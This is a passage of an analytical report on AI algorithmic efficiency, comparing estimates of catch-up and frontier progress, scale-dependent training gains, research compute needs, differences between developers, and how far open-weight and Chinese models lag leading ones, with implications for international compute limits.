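In this formula, a single improvement in b produces both kinds of progress. In practice, one can occur without the other. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By training on its outputs (distillation), a follower might build an equally good model with 10²⁴, a tenfold gain in catch-up. But as Ho points out, distillation does not let a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP go beyond the best existing model. Catch-up is also fast when the first company to reach a new level did so with mediocre methods and a great deal of compute, because others can then match it with much less compute without inventing anything.

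The rate an analyst needs depends on the question. Suppose a government wants to know when a rival limited to 10²⁵ FLOP could catch up with an existing model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The rival must wait about 25 months if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 12 months at 10-fold and 9 months at 20-fold, and then needs time for the training run itself.

A government that fears a rival has secretly overtaken everyone needs the estimate of frontier progress. If the rival had the same compute as the leaders and methods a year ahead of theirs, it would lead by about 0.3 units, which the best models normally gain in six or seven months. That would be a serious lead, but far smaller than "twenty times the effective compute" suggests. Both kinds of progress matter for an agreement that limits compute. Frontier progress determines whether someone could build the first dangerous model below the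 limit, and catch-up progress determines how soon others could then copy it with less compute.

### How well the estimates survive criticism

The most obvious problem is the shortage of data. At the level of 40 in Scher's analysis, the rate ranges from about 8-fold to 17,000-fold a year depending on which single model is left out. Two releases close together can produce absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which over a year would come to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. Scher replies that the high rates don't depend on a few odd models. The compute needed fell by less than tenfold a year at only three of his twelve levels. When a critic attributed the high rates to Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, Scher repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold,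 the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. The exact figure is still unreliable, but this result makes it hard to attribute the high rates to one or two models.

Guessed compute figures are a harder problem, especially for closed models. Scher's method keeps only the lowest figure at each level, so one wrong entry can determine the whole trend line. Early versions of his analysis gave rates of about 200-fold because Epoch AI's entries for a couple of models were wrong. The data also omit OpenAI's o1, which has no good public compute estimate but probably reached Grok 3's level first, perhaps with less compute. As a result, the line starts at Grok 3 and falls more steeply than it should. But Scher's critic expected missing closed models to make the measured rate too low overall, so it is unclear whether a correction would raise or lower it.

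Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and their colleagues tested for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they had not. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against selective reporting and training for particular tests, but weaker evidence against a general drift towards benchmark-like tasks, which would raise scores on both groups. Scher's index has a related bias because it includes tasks that require models to use software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for such work in 2023. Ho thinks benchmark tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates.

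Whitfill (2025) raises a deeper objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 2024 study assumed that efficiency depends only on the date, so that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. This is clearly false, since Mertens and colleagues find that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. The error matters mainly if developers' choices of compute and data depend on how good their methods are, which they probably do.

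If developers with better methods choose smaller datasets because they feel less need for large ones, small datasets will be paired with low losses, and the fit will underestimate how much extra data helps. Too much of the improvement over the years is then attributed to the passage of time, so the measured rate is too high. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the measured rate is too low. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when the correlation between methods and data was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5.

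He suspects that the measured rate is too high. The exponent β, which describes how fast loss falls with more data, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed, but the 2024 study put it at about 0.04. Because the estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, it could be about nine times too high. The growth rate is an exponent, so if the error applied to the whole estimate, dividing the rate by nine would reduce the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to about 1.12-fold.

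That is an extreme reading. Whitfill derived the factor only for the data term and calls it a first pass. He also says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its dataset. Ho still calls the argument a potentially devastating rebuttal of his own paper.

Later studies reduce the problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe. Using this method, Ho, Denain and their colleagues estimated a 6-fold improvement. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated about 3.5-fold, which they describe as consistent with the 2024 result. Some of the problem remains in both studies, because they still have to compare developers who chose how much compute to use.

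Whitfill would prefer experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method. The existing experiments give lower rates of improvement. Ho calculates that those by Gundlach and colleagues imply a 2.2-fold improvement a year at 10²³ FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues used training runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and took the effect of data from other studies. Their experiments also suggest that some efficiency gains grow with compute, whereas most statistical estimates assume they don't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the standard method misspecified for this reason.

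### The missing measurement of post-training

The largest gap concerns reasoning models, which developers have worked on most since late 2024. According to a table in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho and Berg (2025) found that the first reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10-fold on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this gain as about as large as the transformer's on at least some benchmarks. The 2024 study estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 46.

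This was a single step, and nobody knows how often such steps occur. Earlier studies of individual post-training techniques usually found gains of 5-fold to 30-fold from each. Anthropic's safety policy uses a rate of 3-fold a year for post-training, but this is an informal estimate given without an argument. Too little data on post-training compute is public to support a better estimate.

Indirect evidence suggests that the step was large. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Not all of this is training efficiency, because reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, and most datasets leave out the compute used to teach them to reason. Scher thinks this omission amounts to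 less than 10% for most of the models he used, but not for Grok 4, which had extensive post-training. As developers put more compute into post-training, estimates that count only the initial run will increasingly overstate efficiency.

Threefold is probably too low for catching up since 2023. That estimate comes from a period before reasoning models and largely before distillation, and even Scher's critic agreed that the true rate is higher. Sixtyfold depends too heavily on one level of one index. An analyst who needs a single number could reasonably use tenfold, and should repeat the calculation with threefold and twentyfold to see whether the conclusion still holds.

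### A forecast that came due

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, still takes its training rate from the 2024 study. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, which runs to September 2026, includes no estimate of the rate newer than Ho's.

A forecast could have provided a better test, but Scher and the critic who thought his method unreliable predicted nearly the same thing. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute needed to train a model that scored 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9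 × 10²⁴. In the comments on his post, the critic predicted 3 × 10²³, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

The date has passed, but the forecast can't be settled as written because the index has changed. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page now lists the same model at 32.9, half its old score, so 65 is now a much harder target. The natural substitute is to find the cheapest model that scores about 33.

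Many models have passed that level. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page ranks the model 100th of 242 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, down from 10th of 142 at its release. Willison (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3, and all 27 billion parameters are active, the 6ND rule gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek used. Qwen 3.8 27B would then be a much better model trained with somewhat more compute, whereas the forecast was about training an equally good model with far less.

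For Scher's central prediction to hold, a model with fewer than a billion active parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would have to score about 33. At the top of his interval, the model could have nearly nine billion. Deciding between the two predictions would take a published score and token count for a model of that size.

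## Whether efficiency gains depend on having large compute

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute on a small hidden cluster as in one of the world's largest data centres. But some of the most important gains seem to grow with the size of the training run, and may be tiny or absent in small runs.

### How one invention can look like yearly progress

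Suppose an old and a new method follow the two scaling laws below for avoidable loss, the part above the floor. Here x is training compute, counted in units of the amount at which the methods perform equally well:

old method: avoidable loss = x^(−0.06)

new method: avoidable loss = x^(−0.09)

To match the new method at compute x, the old method needs compute x^1.5, because (x^1.5)^(−0.06) equals x^(−0.09). The efficiency gain is x^1.5 / x = x^0.5, which is 10-fold at x = 100 and 100-fold at x = 10,000.

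If developers use four times as much compute each year and nobody invents anything else, the new method's efficiency gain over the old one doubles every year. An analyst who compares each year's models with the old method will record that doubling as progress, while one who compares them with the new method will find no progress.

Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with curves from real models. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. Relative to ordinary transformers, the series is always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. A high rate of progress against an old reference method is therefore no evidence that today's methods are still improving.

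This effect can inflate estimates from studies that follow the leading models as their compute grows, but it can't explain why the compute needed for a fixed score keeps falling. Once developers have adopted a new method, a given score takes the same amount of compute every year until something else improves. Scher's median of 16-fold a year came from following fixed scores between 2023 and 2025, so it needs another explanation, such as newer methods or better data. Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

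### Small changes that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold saving that the 2024 study of language models implied for 2012 to 2023. They swapped components in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute each altered version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest single effect came from normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. Doing it before each layer's main calculation, as modern models do, was 1.87 times as efficient as doing it afterwards. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, changed efficiency by less than 5%.

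These gains overlap a great deal. When the researchers reverted four components together to approximate the 2017 transformer, they expected efficiency to fall by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. They suggest that an old component may perform far worse in a modern model than it did in its original one, as a Model T engine might in a modern car. The same effect limited the combined gain from moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer to 7.9-fold.

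The outside estimates for mixture-of-experts designs and data, together with a factor of 1.6 for better tokenization, bring the total to about 76. That leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### Curves with different slopes

The researchers looked for the missing factor in the slopes of the curves relating loss to compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, an older Nvidia model. Avoidable loss fell with compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs, −0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and −0.093 for the modern one. Most of the change in slope came from the switch to the transformer, while later refinements mostly cut the compute needed by a similar factor at every scale. At these rates, each tenfold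 increase in compute makes the modern transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM about 2.4 times as large.

The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Their rule put most of any increase in compute into the model, but the Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the text should grow about as fast as the model. With 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 1.2 trillion parameters trained on about 140 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.

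At 10²⁰ FLOP the two rules produce almost equally good models, so a small experiment would hardly have shown the error. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the Chinchilla rule gives a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they use for 2023. Their formula gives a gain of about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Putting everything together at the 2023 budget, they reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

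| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total. Efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year over the whole period, compared with 2.8-fold in the earlier study. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. In the paper's first version, which *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises, the 2025 budget was 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the same two changes accounted for 91%.

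Algorithmic progress looks much slower for small training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the efficiency gain over the period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in a decade. Using the first version's figures, Forethought estimates a total gain of 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold at the frontier. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so later improvements did little for small runs.

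### How far to trust the extrapolation

The obvious weakness is that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 extends their curve across about five orders of magnitude. Ho, who calls a similar extrapolation heroic, points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale. The gap between the slopes could narrow or widen beyond the range anyone has tested.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap 25% larger or smaller while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, so the claim that a few changes dominate is more robust than the estimate of a 3,360-fold gain.

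The slopes could be wrong if the researchers tuned one design better than the other. Engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but very little literature covers LSTMs at scale. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. Similarly, plain gradient descent long looked much worse than other optimisers for training transformers, until researchers found settings that closed most of the gap.

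The study also stops in 2023. One critic counts more than 40 innovations that it did not test, and lists many from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, three leading Chinese models. These include a more compact memory for attention, training to predict several tokens at once, and an optimiser called Muon, which the critic thinks is worth about a factor of two by itself. Gundlach and colleagues left these out because they were explaining an estimate that ended in 2023. Their own results suggest that 40 such gains would not multiply in full, but several twofold gains could still combine into a large one. Nobody has yet measured which of these innovations change the slope.

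Some of the study's omissions may make efficiency gains depend more on scale. The study treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant gain of at most twofold, but Forethought cites two later papers in which the gain grows with compute. One reports a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Because the larger gain is reported at lower compute, the papers are better evidence that the gain grows than of how large it is.

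Reinforcement learning for reasoning, the most important innovation since 2023, probably has a minimum scale too. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before training can reward the solution, and Forethought reports that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But no study has measured how the gain varies with compute.

### Methods that fail in small trials, and methods that fade

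*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two classes. Compute-independent innovations bring similar gains at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help large training runs but do little for small runs or even harm them. The paper classes the transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20-fold to 50-fold, along with mixture-of-experts designs, at 7-fold to 11-fold. It classes layer normalisation and rotary encoding, the newer way of representing word order, as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7-fold each.

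These figures come from published results, and some of the comparisons are loose. For example, the 11-fold figure is the ratio of the chip-hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B to those DeepSeek used to train V3. The two models differ in many other ways, including the chips and data used to train them.

The researchers also ran experiments, training models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured the gain from adding each technique to a plain baseline:

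| Technique | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with Flash Attention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The last two techniques simplify attention, and the researchers had classed both as compute-dependent. As expected, both made the smaller model less efficient and had almost no net effect on the larger one. But neither improved efficiency at either size. The techniques classed as compute-independent lost about half of their combined benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, whereas a compute-independent gain should stay about the same. The two model sizes are too close together to establish a trend.

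The results illustrate how a small trial can understate or overstate an efficiency gain. A developer might reject sparse attention after testing it on the smaller model, or expect a 3.5-fold gain from a combination that gives half as much at a somewhat larger scale. Forethought cites a study of data filtering in which the gain disappeared entirely. Removing poor text helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

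### Discovering a method is cheaper than proving it

A developer needs compute to find a new method, to check that it still works at scale, and to train a model large enough to benefit from it. The amounts needed for these three stages can differ by many orders of magnitude. A rival that lacks compute for the last two may still be able to find a method, or read about someone else's discovery.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Barnett traced each innovation to the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for that paper's experiments. About half needed no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and about half used no more than 10²¹ FLOP in total, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone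 are unlikely to slow research dramatically, and that American export controls probably leave rival states with enough chips to do it.

His count understates the compute needed to discover improvements in algorithmic efficiency as defined here. Thirteen of the 36 innovations only perform the same calculation faster or spread it over more chips. They raise utilisation, which counts as part of training compute, and most needed almost no operations to test. Of the other 23, seven took less than 10²¹ FLOP, and all seven date from 2021 or earlier.

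The more recent ideas often took much more compute. DeepSeek's experiments for multi-head latent attention, its more compact memory for attention, took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP. But in 2024 DeepSeek needed only 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP to test a new way of balancing work between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do the balancing experiments in about ten days and the attention experiments in a year and a half.

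Barnett finds that the compute used to develop a new method, excluding methods that needed a negligible amount, has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, by 2028 the median method will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s to develop. He notes that even these amounts are 10 to 100 times smaller than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

The estimates could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so the research used more compute than estimated. But the researchers had plenty of compute, and people with less might have made the same discoveries without using as much. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 5% of the compute or 95%.

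The two changes that dominate the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues took very different amounts of compute to discover. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Their smaller transformer already outperformed a translation model that had taken 23 times as much compute, so the advantage was easy to see. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the transformer work, because Kaplan's mistake hardly shows in small runs. A rival with little compute can therefore discover a scale-dependent method if its advantage already appears in small experiments, but would miss one whose advantage appears only in larger runs.

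Engineers at the largest companies describe a long process of elimination. In *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 podcast interview by Patel, the two senior Google researchers said they try many ideas in small experiments that may take an hour or two, test the promising ones at medium scale, and then move the survivors into larger runs. Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, gave even a brilliant idea a 2% chance of working. He also said that improvements fail to work well together "50% of the time". At the largest scale, engineers often get only one attempt and have to work out what went right or wrong without a comparison. These figures were offhand, but the overlapping gains in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make it easy to believe that improvements are hard to combine.

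In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) discusses Barnett's findings alongside this interview. A group with eight H100s could make many discoveries and would be practically impossible to find, but testing ideas at scale would take a larger cluster, which leaves more evidence.

Researchers disagree about how large that cluster must be. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports Tom Davidson's argument that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson points out that progress has not slowed even though the world has capacity for fewer frontier training runs as they grow. Josephson, who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. He thinks experiments of that size are probably enough to recognise a scale-dependent gain. If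 he is right, a rival needs a medium-sized cluster to test new methods, but not one of the largest in the world.

### A hidden cluster and a known one

Suppose one state hides 1,000 H100s while its rival openly operates 100,000. In a ninety-day run at 40% utilisation, the hidden cluster can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the rival's about 3 × 10²⁶.

The hidden cluster is large enough for research. It could repeat DeepSeek's experiments on latent attention in less than five days, and its researchers could learn about most published methods by reading the papers. They also have less to validate, because they only need methods that work in runs of up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they can test those at full size. They could not be sure how an idea would perform in a run 100 times larger, but they would only need to know that if they got more chips.

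Developers with less compute gain less from the same methods. By the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be about six times as large in a run with a hundred times the compute. That hundredfold increase would cut avoidable loss by about 27% with LSTMs, compared with about 35% with modern transformers. Steeper curves therefore make a larger rival's extra chips more valuable, even when both developers know the same methods.

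Even if efficiency gains depend on scale, the hidden cluster could still be dangerous. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a predecessor trained with 11 times as much compute. A thousand H100s could repeat its training in little more than three weeks, although the state would also need the recipe and comparable data. Scale dependence makes it harder for a small cluster to match large runs done at the same time, but the compute needed to reach an existing capability can still fall.

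An inspector could count every chip in the known cluster correctly and still be far wrong about its models. A secret method that matched the best public one at 10²² FLOP but had a scaling exponent 10% larger would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.8 in the hidden cluster's largest run, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by 2.8 in the known cluster's, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Public experiments also give less guidance at the larger scale, because developers have published far fewer of their recipes there. The range of plausible efficiency should therefore be wider for the known cluster than for the hidden one.

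Limiting the size of training runs would hold back both states' scale-dependent methods. Forethought infers that such a limit would stay effective for longer than MIRI's assumption of a threefold yearly gain suggests, which weakens the case for also banning research. Letting runs grow while trying to suppress new methods looks less promising, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice, and even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Both inferences assume that future gains will resemble those before 2023. If most gains now come from data and post-training, a limit on compute might hold back a small cluster much less than the history of the transformer suggests.

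## How much developers differ, and how long their methods stay secret

The possible error in an outsider's estimate depends on how much developers differ in efficiency and how long one of them can keep a better method secret.

### Separating the developer from the compute

The best evidence on differences between developers comes from the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues compared. Each model has a score y, between 0 and 1, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The researchers turned the scores into log-odds, which straightens out the S-curve that benchmark scores follow, and fitted

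ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

C is training compute. The period term, δ, takes one value for each of three periods between October 2022 and March 2025 and captures the progress that all developers shared. The developer term, ν, captures whatever makes one organisation's models systematically better or worse than expected from their compute and date. The last term, ε, is the remaining variation specific to each model. The fitted β is 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute.

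Dividing any of the other terms by β converts it into an equivalent change in compute. Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period and the last:

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model of late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the two periods, the same pace that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found. But the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. The fit shows no shared progress in the next nine months, so a smooth yearly rate describes these data poorly.

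The developer terms convert the same way. The table compares each main developer with the average small one. The ranges are rough calculations from the study's standard errors and are, if anything, too narrow, because they don't include the uncertainty in β.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | 41–92× |
| Microsoft | 60× | 37–99× |
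| 01.AI | 23× | 9–57× |
| xAI | 13× | 0.2–950× |
| OpenAI | 10× | 0.2–550× |
| Anthropic | 9× | 0.2–390× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | 2–22× |
| Google | 6× | 2–19× |
| Meta | 5× | 1–23× |
| DeepSeek | 2× | 0.6–8× |

The headline 61-fold difference in efficiency is between Nvidia and small developers, many of them non-profits. A government can learn little from it about the companies at the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each have only a handful of models in the data, and the fit is consistent with their being anywhere from less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficient.

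The figures for Nvidia and Microsoft also depend heavily on how the two companies build small models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, for example, by removing parts of a larger model and retraining the rest on the larger model's outputs. The compute figure in the study matches the compute for the retraining alone. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Mertens and colleagues deliberately count datasets and teacher models as part of the developer effect, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms.

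Models from the same developer differ almost as much as developers do. After controlling for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this variation is deliberate, since a company may tune one model for code and another for conversation. On hard MATH problems, the ratio rises to 186, probably because only some developers focused on mathematics.

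### A strong trend and a weak forecast

This study has evidence both for and against using compute as a guide to model quality. The best MMLU-Pro score in the data rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Growth in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the change of developer 0.3. GPT-4.5's use of compute, which was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, subtracted 1.3. The researchers calculate that compute explains 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, which they round to 80–90% at the frontier.

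Compute predicts less reliably which of two rivals in the same year has the better model. Suppose they are equally efficient on average, and one uses ten times as much compute as the other. The model with more compute then has an expected lead of 0.79 in log-odds. If individual models vary as much as the 41-fold ratio implies, and the variation follows a bell curve, the model with less compute will still score higher about one time in eight. If its developer is also three times as efficient as the rival, it will score higher more than one time in four. With a 5,000-fold difference in compute, the model with less would practically never score higher.

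The same variation limits how accurately an analyst can predict a single model's score. If the analyst knows the model's compute, release date and developer exactly, and the regression predicts a score of 50%, the actual score would fall between 35% and 65% in about eight cases out of ten. Flagship models may be more predictable, because developers test them more carefully and don't usually specialise them, but the study doesn't measure flagships separately.

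The 80–90% figure is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers had to use a website's guesses for the size and training data of large closed models. Their compute figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's later Grok 4. If they had used the Grok 4 figure instead, compute would still contribute about 2.2 of the 2.5, so this error alone would not change the conclusion.

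The researchers repeated the analysis without the guessed figures, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, and again found that compute dominated. This check has a worse problem, because it puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴. The 6ND rule gives the higher number if N includes all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token.

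With the lower figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B but scored 73%, compared with 30% for Llama. At the study's β, the extra compute explains roughly a quarter of that difference. DeepSeek's efficiency in the table is probably too low for the same reason. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β, so the regression would have to be rerun to find how much of the 80–90% would remain. Compute probably still explains most of the rise to GPT-4.5, an enormous model, but much less of the rise among models whose compute is well documented.

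The study also relies mainly on one exam, and it omits reasoning models, for which differences in post-training might be largest.

### How far followers are behind

A developer's advantage matters less if others soon acquire it. Outsiders cannot see how long a method stays secret, so analysts instead measure the capability lag, which is the time between a capability first appearing in any public model and first appearing in a given group's models. Most of the data concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and many of the best of these are Chinese.

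Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it counted back to the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score, instead of merely being hard to tell apart from the leader. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

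Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, measures how long open models took to match each score that a closed model had reached first on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. The team suspects that open developers train towards the public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training data. Some of the difference may be an artefact of hosting, because people who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside companies, which sometimes serve them badly. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests.

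Government testers have reported similar figures. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, 4 to 7 months behind. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

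In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag U.S. models by six to eight months. But Moonshot itself acknowledged in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

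The estimated lag depended heavily on the measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which weights coding and agent tasks heavily, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary score for the broader Epoch index. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed that the lag was six months and that Moonshot was further behind in the initial training run than in post-training.

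A general score can mislead about specific abilities, such as hacking. Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* contrasted that estimate with Kimi K3's arrival ten weeks later. But the British and American institutes tested the model together and found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), so its release is little evidence against Amodei's estimate.

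The newest figures, from December, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Ergo is American, so a lag for open-weight models doesn't necessarily mean a lag for China. The closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched was an older one. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it was still 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

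Nearly all these figures measure how long ago the frontier reached the performance that a follower has now matched. That can be much shorter than the time the follower will need to match today's leader. For Kimi K3, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, around the turn of the year. That would be a lag of almost nine months, with a range from under seven to over 12.

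Analysts disagree about whether followers are catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) timed how long open models took to match the first leading model of each of three eras, and found that the time roughly halved with each era. Open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after roughly 17 months. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of agents. The WeirdML team, by contrast, found that the gap had been growing since January 2025.

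The two results are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long other developers take to match one model per era, while the leaders keep releasing better ones. The measured time also depends on the choice of tests. The WeirdML team reports that DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on several scores after 4.3 months, about half the time that Cloutier and colleagues give. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend.

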